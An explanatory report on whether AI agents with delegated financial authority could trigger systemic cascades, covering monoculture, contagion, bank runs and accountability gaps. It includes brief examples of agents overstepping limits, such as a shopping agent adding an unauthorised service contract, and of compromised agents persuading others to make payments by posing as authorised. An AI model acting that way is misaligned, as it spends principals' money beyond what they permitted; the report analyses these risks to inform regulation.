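# Could AI Agents Acting on Delegated Authority Cause an Economic Cascade for Which No One Answers?

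## What is being delegated, and what could fail

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing an order or moving money, rather than only giving answers. Firms and private individuals have begun to let agents buy, pay, trade and move deposits on their behalf. The *Mills Review* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave, describes a move from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The FCA expects risk to shift as a result, from harm inside a single firm towards harm across the whole financial system. This raises the questions of whether many agents, each acting for somebody, could together stop a market or a payment system from working, and whether anyone would have to answer for it if they did.

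### Authority and its limits

The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Delegated authority is the set of actions the principal has permitted the agent to take. Economists have long studied how this relationship fails when the agent is human. Human agents have their own motives, and may withhold information or put those motives first. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, say that most present-day AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but that an agent with a badly specified objective can still work against its principal. An agent with a sensible objective can also overstep if the limits of its permission are unclear.

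Suppose a woman tells her shopping agent to replace a broken washing machine by Saturday, for around £400. No machine at that price can arrive in time, so the agent buys one for £460 and accepts a three-year service plan at £8 a month because it comes with free weekend delivery. The extra £60 is perhaps within "around £400", but she neither allowed nor forbade a service contract, which will cost her £288 over the three years. Although no software malfunctioned, she would say that the agent exceeded its authority, and the retailer would say that an agent with her card details placed a valid order.

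Her agent might hand the delivery to a second agent at the retailer, which books a courier through a third. This is a delegation chain, in which one agent or firm passes part of a task to another, which may pass it on again. The courier's agent may never receive the price limit she gave her own agent. Tomašev and colleagues apply an old idea from the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. In current AI systems, safety filters and system instructions set the limits of that zone, and the model complies with anything within them. The researchers argue that as chains lengthen, small mismatches of intent can spread quickly from agent to agent because none of them questions the instructions it receives.

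It also matters whether anyone can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues list executing a trade and deleting a database among the irreversible tasks. They think these need tighter limits on authority and liability than reversible tasks such as drafting an email. Much of what firms might delegate to agents in finance is irreversible.

The same paper treats delegation as assigning authority and responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing up a task. An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and nobody can make any party explain it, correct it and pay for it. (Theories of responsibility differ on when such a gap is real.) The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the stability of the UK financial system, took up the problem in November 2026. The committee regards accountability, liability and compensation for bad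 automated transactions as unresolved, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had, and the last of these is already hard to establish in the washing machine example.

### Common shocks and cascades

If one firm's agent misbehaves, the firm loses money and the damage usually ends there. A systemic failure stops a market, payment system or sector from doing its job. For agents to cause one, many of them would normally have to go wrong within a short time, which can happen in two ways.

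In a common shock, one fault or signal hits many agents at the same time, even if they have no contact with each other. Developers build many agents on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, so a flaw in the model can turn up in all of them. The fault can also lie in ordinary software. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, gives the example of a supplier's faulty update that could make the trading systems of several institutions miscalculate their risk together. The underlying condition is called monoculture, which means that many decision-makers depend on the same model, data or rule.

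A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failing agent or firm causes others to fail. For example, the cash-management agents of several companies might move deposits out of a bank after bad news. If the bank sold bonds to meet the withdrawals, the price of those bonds could fall, and agents at other firms that hold them could reach their loss limits and sell too. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee thinks widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. The committee adds that this could happen even if each system does what its owner intended.

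How far a cascade runs depends on how many further failures each failure causes. Call the average R. One initial failure causes R more, each of those causes R more in turn, which makes R² in the next round, and so on:

total = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), when R is below 1.

(To see why, call the total S. Multiplying every term by R gives the same series without its leading 1, so RS = S − 1, and rearranging gives the formula.) At R = 0.5 the expected total is 2 failures, including the first. At R = 0.9 it is 10, five times as many, even though R has less than doubled. At R = 1 or above the sum has no finite value, and the cascade is not guaranteed to stop.

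These averages can mislead. If knock-on failures occur independently and follow a Poisson distribution, then at R = 0.9 about 41% of first failures do not spread. The average of 10 comes from a minority of long chains. A market could therefore run close to R = 1 for years and have a record of small, self-contained accidents.

R varies with conditions. A bank with plenty of spare cash absorbs losses and passes fewer of them on, which lowers R. Falling prices weaken everyone who holds the same assets, which raises it. Even a cascade with R above 1 eventually ends, at the latest when no firms are left to fail. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses or limits activity when a measure, such as a price fall, crosses a set threshold. It is meant to lower R during a cascade, but it does not fix a flaw that every agent already has.

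The two mechanisms can also combine. If a common shock causes K firms to fail at once, and each failure sets off its own cascade, the expected total is roughly K/(1 − R), as long as the cascades do not overlap. If 50 firms fail initially, the expected total is 100 at R = 0.5 and 500 at R = 0.9. The cause is therefore hard to identify from the number of failures, since 100 failures could mean 100 firms with the same fault and no spread, or 10 firms with the fault and an R of 0.9. More varied models would help in the first case, and pauses and bigger cash buffers would help in the second.

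### How far delegation has gone

Some of the most detailed recent figures cover UK finance and come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. Among those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

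Most of those agents have little authority. The same 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions. About 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", where a human must approve certain actions. Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with limited real-time human involvement. A firm can be counted in more than one of these categories.

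Firms most often used agents as productivity tools and for coding, and 16% used them for automated communication with customers. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. So these firms still rarely let an agent commit large sums without asking, which is the kind of delegation that would matter most for a cascade.

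Dependence on outside suppliers has gone much further. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated as highly material to their business, the share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own. For assurance about third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' statements and contracts.

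Those numbers make a common shock easier to imagine, but they do not measure monoculture, since a hundred firms could in principle buy from a hundred vendors. DIGIT does report heavy concentration in computing capacity, with the three largest providers accounting for 79% of cloud and computing relationships. An outage there would mostly stop agents from acting, but a flaw in a shared foundation model could leave them running and acting wrongly, which may be worse.

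The survey has other limitations. Participation was voluntary, as Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, and the firms described themselves. The regulators warn that changes in respondents and scope limit comparison with earlier years. According to Wraight, ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, so those ten strongly influence any percentage of systems. Percentages of firms also don't measure the money involved, and one agent that controls a large company's cash could matter more than fifty that draft emails.

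CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. The difference from the 2% in the British survey is probably mostly one of definition. If "autonomy" includes acting within preset rules, a large share of the British firms would qualify as well.

Less is known about delegation outside finance. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, drew on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK businesses between January and April. The share using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. But that share covers every kind of use, from chatbots to agents that can spend a company's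 money, so it does not show how many agents can sign a contract, reorder stock or pay a supplier. The Bank and FCA survey does not provide this information either, because it covers only financial firms. It also leaves out consumers' own agents. People seem wary of those for now. In the FCA's *AI consumer research*, willingness to use AI in financial services fell as its autonomy rose.

### Neighbouring dangers

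Official reports often discuss AI agents alongside other economic dangers from AI. The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, covers swings in investors' expectations about AI companies' earnings, the complex and circular financing of AI investment, the growing threat from cyber and operational risks, and the difficulty of controlling agents. These risks lead to harm in different ways, so evidence for one is not evidence for another, although it makes sense for a committee responsible for all of them to discuss them together.

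A fall in AI share prices hurts investors and lenders who expected too much, and it could happen even if no agent had ever placed an order. Mass job loss would hurt the economy by reducing wages and spending, and it could happen because AI did its work well. The data so far show little sign of such job loss. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years, and on average they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

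*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes deliberate cyberattacks, which have a culprit even if no one finds them, as misuse. It classes cascading failures as systemic risks, which no single actor intends and for which responsibility is spread across many. That category also includes mass unemployment, so it doesn't isolate cascades. According to DIGIT, 57% of the firms that answered the British survey saw a high or severe risk today that attackers will exploit AI-related cyber threats on a large scale, and 80% saw one over the next one to three years. Those figures measure concern about attackers, so they are little evidence of whether agents with no attacker behind them would bring down a market.

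This risk overlaps with others. A slump in AI shares could start a cascade among trading agents, and a thief could hijack an agent that has wide authority. Such events are relevant here because of what the agents do next.

Four views dominate the argument over whether agents could cause a systemic failure and who would answer for it. The first is that shared models make agents fail together, because a single flaw in a popular foundation model causes the same mistake at many firms on the same day. The second is that agents amplify shocks by reacting to each other. Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, sees this danger in trading agents that respond in unison. The third is that no one would be answerable, since the principal, the developer and every firm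 along a delegation chain could each blame someone else. The fourth, opposed to the other three, is that existing frictions, such as human approval, spending limits and banks' reluctance to hand over authority, would contain a failure before it became systemic.

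## The case that shared models make agents fail together

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives the fullest mathematical version of this view. Nagaraj and Lee are economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but they write in their own names rather than the Fed's and call the work preliminary. They start from a premise of bank supervision, that firms mostly get into trouble separately, so the rest of the system can absorb the losses. They think this stops being true once many agents run on the same foundation model.

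### The harm one agent can do

A bank estimates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the fraction of the debt it would then fail to recover, and the amount outstanding. A 2% chance of default on a £100,000 loan, with 40% unrecoverable, gives an expected loss of £800. Nagaraj and Lee build the same kind of product for an agent:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach.

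The probability grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. The economists simulate a customer-service agent that takes 12 consequential steps in a session. If h is 0.4% for financial harm, the chance of at least one such harm is about 4.7% per session. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the fraction that nobody manages to reverse. Reach, which they call "blast radius", is the money, accounts or records the agent can touch, including through permissions it rarely uses.

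An attacker can raise all three factors at once. In the simulation, an attack raises h to 18%, cuts the recoverable fraction of the harm from 85% to 25%, and multiplies reach by 2.5. The chance of at least one harmful action rises to 91%, and the formula gives an expected harm about 240 times higher. Attacks occur in 3% of all sessions but 98% of the worst 1%. The simulated loss averages $1,775 per session, which is higher than the $838 found by multiplying the separate averages of the three factors, because bad values of the factors tend to occur together.

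The comparison with banking fails when the harm can't be repaired with money. A bank holds capital against unexpected losses, and this works because money can replace lost money, but no reserve can undo the leak of a database. For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee prove that neither detection nor rollback can bring the worst losses below a certain level. Only prevention can, which means the agent lacks the power to take the action at all. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the action before it completes, and they acknowledge that if review does catch some of these actions, it can partly replace prevention. That is a large concession in practice, since a bank can hold a big payment until a person approves it.

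### A floor that more agents cannot lower

Mistakes average out across a firm's many agents if they are independent, but less so if the agents share a base model. In the simulation, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. In a group of 256 independent agents, the reserve falls to $153 each, against an expected loss of $59. If the 256 agents share a base model, it falls only to $782 each.

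Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a theorem about expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases. At the 95% level, one ranks all possible outcomes by loss, takes the worst 5% and averages them. (The alternative is to report only the loss at the edge of that 5%, which ignores how much worse things can get beyond it.)

Suppose each agent's loss has two parts. One part is its own, with an average of μ. The other comes from a common shock, which occurs with probability p and costs every agent M. As the number of agents grows, their own losses average out to μ per agent. The cost of the shock doesn't average out, because everyone pays it at the same time. If τ is the level, such as 95%, and p is no larger than 1 − τ, then with very many agents

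expected shortfall per agent = M × p/(1 − τ) + μ.

The economists' example uses p = 3%, τ = 95%, M = 1 and μ = 0.15. The shock occurs in 3% of cases, all of them among the worst 5%, so it is present in three-fifths of the tail and contributes 0.6 to the floor. Adding 0.15 gives a floor of 0.75, whereas the ordinary expected loss is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. Adding more agents does not change the floor. In their simulation of 2,048 agents, expected shortfall settled at 0.752.

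The average number of failures shows little about how likely they are to happen together. For example, suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms fail in an average year and about 19 in a 1-in-200 bad year.

Now suppose that half of each firm's 1% risk of failure comes from a fault in a model that all the firms use, and that this fault would bring down every one of them. On average, 10 firms still fail, but there is now a 1-in-200 chance that all 1,000 do.

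| | Independent failures | Half the risk from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Average in a year without the shared fault | 10 | 5 |
| 1-in-200 outcome | about 19 | 1,000 |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | about 19 | just over 500 |

In most years the firms with the shared fault look safer, since only about 5 of them fail. A regulator who watched them for 20 years would have a 90% chance of never seeing the fault. Increasing the number of firms to 10,000 would lower the 1-in-200 outcome from 1.9% of firms failing to about 1.3% if the firms were independent, but with the shared fault it would stay at 100%.

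Much of this conclusion is already in the premise. If one fault hits every user, adding more users offers no protection, and the theorem adds only the exact amount of risk that remains. The dispute is over how likely such a fault is and how many users it would bring down. Firms give their agents different instructions, spending limits and tools, so the same flaw might empty one firm's account and do nothing at another. If the shared fault brought down only one user in ten, the bad year would bring down roughly 105 firms, which is still more than five times the independent figure but far fewer than all 1,000.

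If the 1,000 firms were spread evenly over five models with independent faults instead of sharing one, an average of 10 would still fail each year. A bad year would occur about once every 40 years instead of every 200, and usually a little over 200 firms would fail in it. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single foundation model in advance. Whether that would work depends on whether different models fail independently. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in simulated markets, suggests that adding providers does not address the main cause of joint failures.

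### The point at which failures multiply

So far the agents have failed together without affecting one another. In the monograph they can also pass a compromise to each other, for instance through shared passwords or tools. The key quantity is again R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Nagaraj and Lee calculate it by multiplying the average number of links per agent by the chance that a compromise crosses a link. If each agent has 20 links, R is 0.8 when that chance is 4% and 2 when it is 10%.

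When R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches only a handful of others, however large the population is. Above 1, it can reach a fixed fraction S of the whole population, where S solves

S = 1 − e^(−RS).

If a fraction S of agents ends up compromised, an average agent faces R × S successful transmissions from them. The chance of facing none is e^(−RS), which must equal the fraction that escapes, 1 − S. Solving for S gives 31% at R = 1.2, 64% at R = 1.6 and 80% at R = 2. A small rise in R near the threshold can therefore turn a local outbreak into one that reaches about a third of all agents. In this model, S is also the chance that an outbreak starting from a single random agent becomes large, so at R = 2 about one in five dies out while still small.

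Segmentation splits the network into blocks that cannot infect each other. At R = 2, an outbreak that starts in one place can reach 80% of an undivided network, 40% if there are two equal blocks, 20% if there are four and 5% if there are sixteen. This assumes that each agent keeps the same number of links, all within its own block. R is then still 2 inside the block where the outbreak starts, so it can still reach 80% of the agents there, but it cannot spread to other blocks.

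The monograph's third chapter finds that segmentation gives stronger protection if firms do not replace the links cut between blocks. It models failures over time as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. Without replacement links, splitting a network into m blocks divides R by m. Failures would grow explosively in a network with R = 1.5, but splitting it into two blocks would lower R to 0.75 in each and prevent this. If firms instead replace each severed link with a new one inside the block, they get only the weaker protection.

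In both results, the cap on an outbreak applies to each starting point separately. Nagaraj and Lee note that an attacker who gets into every block at once can still cause the full outbreak. A bad update to a foundation model used in every block would have the same effect without an attacker. Segmentation therefore defends well against a compromise that begins at one firm but poorly against a common shock.

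Compromise can also spread through messages between agents. A compromised agent can ask a second agent to make a payment, in a request worded to look authorised. The second agent has no technical fault and uses its own legitimate permissions. Suppose technical links give R = 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, for a total of 1.2. A large outbreak would then reach 31% of agents, even though a check of passwords and network connections would have found the system safe. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent persuaded to do harm can also spread the technical compromise. Nagaraj and Lee say that if it can pass on only the persuasion, the combined R is the larger of the two numbers. In this example that is 0.8, so the outbreak stays small.

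### Correlation without a shared fault

Nagaraj and Lee show that agents built on entirely different models may still fail together if they defer to each other. In this part of the monograph, each agent's total harm is its own harm plus a fraction λ of the average total harm among its peers. The peers' harm depends on their own peers in the same way, so the average across all agents is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), which doubles it at λ = 0.5.

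A constant λ increases the harm from a common shock but does not create the shock. Without one, the individual errors of a large number of agents average out, and deference makes the resulting harm larger but still predictable. The result changes if agents defer more under stress. Suppose λ is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress, stress occurs 3% of the time, and each agent's own harm averages 0.15. The average harm per agent is then about 0.17 in calm conditions and 0.375 under stress. The expected shortfall at the 95% level is 0.292, well above the overall average of 0.173. This happens even if no two agents share a model, a tool or a fault, because stress makes all of them more deferential at the same time.

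Using more varied models would not help, since every agent in the example already has its own model. Dividing the agents into groups that experience stress independently would help, but only slowly as the number of groups grows. The excess over the average falls from about 0.12 to 0.023 with 16 groups and 0.011 with 64. Independence would also be hard to achieve, because a market panic spreads across groups.

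The monograph cites an experiment on whether AI agents defer to others, in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a herding test that earlier researchers had given to finance professionals. The models followed their private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which a participant ignores private information and follows the crowd, appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the professionals'. Ordinary models therefore look less prone to herding than humans. But when Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, they joined more cascades, both profitable and unprofitable, so an operator's instructions can apparently change λ.

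Neither finding tests whether λ rises under stress, the assumption that produces the correlation. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture and propose rerunning the experiment with less time, worse information or a higher penalty for being wrong alone. If λ were the same in calm and stressed conditions, deference could still amplify a common shock but could not produce one.

### Why firms might share a model anyway

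Firms might adopt a shared model even if it is dangerous, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) explains why. It shows that a more accurate algorithm can leave its users worse off when all of them adopt it, even if nothing unusual happens.

In their main example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms pick in random order, and each takes the highest remaining name on its list. If both use the algorithm, whoever picks second gets its second choice. An independent recruiter would sometimes have put a different person first. Under the conditions of the theorem, if the recruiter is as accurate as the algorithm, that person is better on average than the second choice on the shared list. The firms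 lose this benefit of independent judgement when they share a list.

Each firm still does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. When it goes first, the algorithm gives it a better pick, and its rival has to choose from the weaker candidates who remain. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and both can end up with worse hires on average than if they had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower. The loss arises when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the recruiters. If it is nearly perfect, the firms hire the best two people and sharing it does no harm.

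The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total value of the hires is about 4% lower than with recruiters. In another with three firms, the value per firm falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. They also find cases where sharing makes no difference or even helps, and they claim only that sharing can cause harm.

The 2021 paper left open how large the loss could become. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that the best achievable total is at most twice what self-interested firms reach, for any number of firms and any number of sources of advice (this is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper). They find this reassuring. The proof requires that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The bound weakens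 as sources violate the ordering condition more severely, and in the extreme there is no bound. That exception matters here because a foundation model with a hidden flaw might err in a consistent direction on the decisions that matter most.

Other researchers have applied the idea to foundation models. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measured how often different systems reject the same individuals, and their results support the suspicion that shared components make this more common. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a quick analogy with farming does not show that shared algorithms are bad, and doubts that a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting some people out everywhere.

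The hiring result is best read as a point about incentives. A firm choosing a model considers the accuracy it gains but has little reason to consider the correlation it adds for everyone else. But a slightly worse hire is much less serious than a payment system that stops working, and Kleinberg and Raghavan do not show that the same incentive leads to a systemic failure.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

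Nagaraj and Lee say their parameters are illustrative. They chose values that make each mechanism visible and calibrated none of them to data from real deployments or markets. Their simulations check that the formulas are right, but not that the formulas describe any actual group of agents. Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem.

The probability of a common shock is especially hard to estimate because an institution may have seen only one such event in its history, or none. In the 1,000-firm example, suppose the shared fault accounts for 0.1 percentage points of each firm's 1% risk instead of 0.5. The 1-in-200 outcome then drops from 1,000 failures to about 18, slightly fewer than with independent failures, and all 1,000 firms fail together only in a 1-in-1,000 event. Ten years of records would hardly help to distinguish the two cases, because the chance of seeing no shared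 fault in that time is 99% at 0.1 points and 95% at 0.5.

Data on total losses, like the count of failures in the previous section, cannot easily show whether the cause was a common fault, contagion or deference. Nagaraj and Lee say that telling the three apart would require deliberately varying conditions, such as which agents may contact each other. The contagion result also assumes that links form at random. Nagaraj and Lee expect other networks to have some threshold, but not at exactly the same place.

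The monograph also measures total harm across agents, which is not quite the same as systemic failure. A thousand small shops could lose their ordering agents for a day while the payment system kept working. But the failure of a single clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades, could stop a market.

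## The case that agents amplify shocks by reacting to each other

Agents can also fail together without sharing a flaw. Agents that work properly, run on different models and follow sensible instructions could still cause a crisis if each protects its own principal in a way that leaves the others worse off. This idea is much older than AI, and its best-known form is a model of bank runs that the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983.

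### Why a sound bank can fail

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, and lend most of the money out for years. Diamond and Dybvig show that this arrangement is useful because people don't know in advance when they will need cash, and normally only some of them need it early. But the arrangement also means a bank cannot pay everyone on the same day.

Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors 1 each. Its assets will bring in 110 if it holds them until they mature, but only 70 if it sells them all today. The bank is solvent, because given time its assets more than cover its debts. If n depositors withdraw, it must sell a fraction n/70 of its assets to pay them. The other 100 − n depositors share whatever the remaining assets bring in later, so each of them gets

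110 × (1 − n/70)/(100 − n).

The table gives the result for one depositor, if the bank pays people in order of arrival until the money runs out.

| Other depositors who withdraw | What she gets if she withdraws | What she gets if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 99 | 0.70 on average | 0 |

A depositor does better by waiting if 17 or fewer others withdraw, and by withdrawing if 18 or more do. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone waits and one in which everyone withdraws. In both, each depositor makes the best choice given what the others do.

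Diamond and Dybvig point out that anything that makes depositors expect a run can start one, including a run at another bank or even sunspots. False news could also start one. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes a hoax from 1814 in his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By his account, a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news of Napoleon's death, and the London market rallied before the hoax was exposed. Danielsson thinks a convincing deepfake about a failing bank could now have a similar effect worldwide within seconds.

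In a bank run, a depositor can be certain that the bank is sound and still be right to withdraw, because other withdrawals change what she will get. This differs from Nagaraj and Lee's model, where agents defer to their peers' judgement. Hansen and Lee found that language models seldom ignore their private information to follow a crowd, but this offers little reassurance about bank runs, where following the crowd may be the correct decision.

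All the depositors in the model decide at once, so it doesn't represent time directly. Speed matters because a bank that has to sell quickly gets a lower price. If the bank had a few weeks and could get 95 for its assets instead of 70, a depositor would do better to wait unless more than 63 others withdrew. If a central bank lent it 100 against those assets, waiting would pay at least 1.10 whatever the others did (ignoring interest on the loan). Deposit insurance also removes the reason to run, because an insured depositor gets her money back whether she withdraws or waits.

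### Two days in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that fund them. It had put much of their money into long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's review, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday. Together, the two sums were more than four-fifths of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning. In 2008, depositors withdrew about $17 billion from Washington Mutual, a larger bank, over the ten days before regulators seized it.

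People did all of this, using phones and online banking. Deposits from venture capital firms were a driving force in the run, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows*, and some of those firms urged the start-ups they had funded to withdraw their money too. The financial technology newsletter Fintech Takes describes a hypothetical version of the run with AI agents. In it, many of the uninsured depositors have told their agents to minimise the risk of loss. Each agent reads the bank's press release, concludes that the bank has become riskier, and moves its user's money elsewhere. The agents don't need to contact each other, and nobody has to persuade anyone to leave.

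Silicon Valley Bank, however, was weaker than the sound bank in the model. At the end of 2022, the unrecorded losses on its bonds were nearly as large as its capital, so depositors had good reason to worry about its assets as well as about other depositors' withdrawals. About 94% of its deposits were also above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance. A bank whose customers are mostly insured households would be much less prone to a run, whether or not those households used agents.

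Although people can already empty a bank in two days, a faster run could do more harm by leaving the bank less time to borrow. On the Thursday evening of its run, Silicon Valley Bank tried to move collateral to the Federal Reserve so that it could borrow more, but it could not do so in time. A run that took minutes would leave a bank no time to try.

### Run or stay

The fullest attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2025), by Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, an economist at the Bank of Canada. It deals mainly with banks and other financial institutions, which may let AI manage their cash and investments. When a shock hits, an institution can either stay or run, which means selling assets, calling in loans and withdrawing funding from others. Running is right if a crisis follows and wrong if it doesn't. But whether a crisis follows depends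 on how many others run, so each institution has to predict what the majority will do and then do it first.

An institution's behaviour can change abruptly even if its goal does not. Danielsson describes that goal as maximising profit without going bankrupt. On perhaps 999 days out of 1,000, bankruptcy is unlikely and only profit matters, but on the remaining day survival comes first. An AI system could buy through every small fall in prices for years and then sell everything in an afternoon, without any change to its instructions.

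Danielsson uses the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm, to show how large the advantage of acting first can be. Several banks had lent Archegos money to bet on shares and had to sell those shares when it could not pay. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura were the slowest to sell and lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

If all 100 depositors run at the same speed, each has a 70% chance of being paid. If 60 of them have agents that always get to the front of the queue, those 60 are paid in full and the other 40 compete for the remaining 10 payouts, so their chance falls to 25%. Any of the 40 would be wise to get an agent too. Once all 100 have one, each depositor's chance is back to 70%, but the run is over much sooner.

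Common data adds to the danger because it can lead many agents to make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 depositors has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless announcement for a sign of trouble and withdrawing. If they make this mistake independently, there is about a 1% chance that at least 18 withdraw, which is enough to make it sensible for the rest to withdraw too. Now suppose 20 of them use agents that interpret the same data feed in the same way, while the other 80 still judge the news for themselves. All 20 agents misread the announcement together 10% of the time, so the chance of a run rises to about 10%. The common shocks in the previous section's examples harmed only the firms that had the fault, but here a fault in the agents of a fifth of the depositors is enough to bring down the bank for all of them.

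Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to be better informed than people, both about an institution's weaknesses and about how others will react to them. Some human depositors leave their money in only because they are unsure, and their hesitation can keep withdrawals below the tipping point. Better information can therefore make a run more likely, although it usually helps stability. In the economists' model, a crisis breaks out when conditions are worse than a certain threshold. As AI's share of the system grows, the threshold shifts, and conditions the system would once have survived cause a crisis.

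AI systems can also react to each other without exchanging messages. If one withdraws money from a market, prices move, and the others may treat the movement as information and withdraw too. Danielsson adds that if the systems keep learning while they operate, these price movements become training data, so the systems learn from each other through a channel that nobody designed and that supervisors may not be able to observe. They could learn to absorb shocks together or to withdraw together. He thinks withdrawing together is more likely if most of them run on the same few models, so this part of his argument partly depends on monoculture.

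The same theory predicts that AI will usually steady markets. If a system judges a shock to be minor, the profitable response is to hold or buy while prices are low, which limits the fall. In *AI and Financial Stability* (2025), slides for a talk to central bankers in Hong Kong, Danielsson summarises the combined effect as lower volatility with fatter tails, meaning calmer ordinary days and more extreme rare ones. He asks whether central banks might conclude from the calmer days that AI had made the system safer, since their risk dashboards mostly track ordinary conditions.

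Official help may also arrive too late to change anyone's decision. Bill Foster, a US congressman, told Banking Dive that only the Federal Reserve can stop a run at a medium-sized bank, by lending through its discount window, and that it can't do this with three-month-old reports. Danielsson thinks the delay could cause runs, since an AI system is more likely to withdraw if it predicts that help will come too late. In the example, a central bank's willingness to lend 100 prevents the run only if the depositors' agents predict that the money will arrive before they must decide whether to withdraw.

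Two parts of Danielsson's case are in tension. He argues that AI will be good at spotting weaknesses and anticipating other institutions. He also argues that AI has the least to learn from in extreme crises, when its decisions matter most, because such crises are rare, each is different, and nobody has good data on how firms and governments will respond to the next one. Both claims could be true of a system that reacts very quickly to events it understands badly. But it would then be hard to predict whether the system would join a run or stay put, and that would depend on details of its training and instructions that a general model leaves out. Researchers have begun to test this with AI depositors in simulated banks. If agents stayed put when they were unsure, as many people do, they could make runs rarer.

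### Barr's warning

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, led the Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank. Barr (2026), in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech given on 16 November, warned that agents may speed up withdrawals when banks are under stress. Customers used to have to make each transfer themselves, but an agent could instantly detect a better interest rate or a sign of instability and move the money on its own. The result could be "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks' usual ways of managing cash or for regulators to step in, as Barr put it in a passage quoted by Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*.

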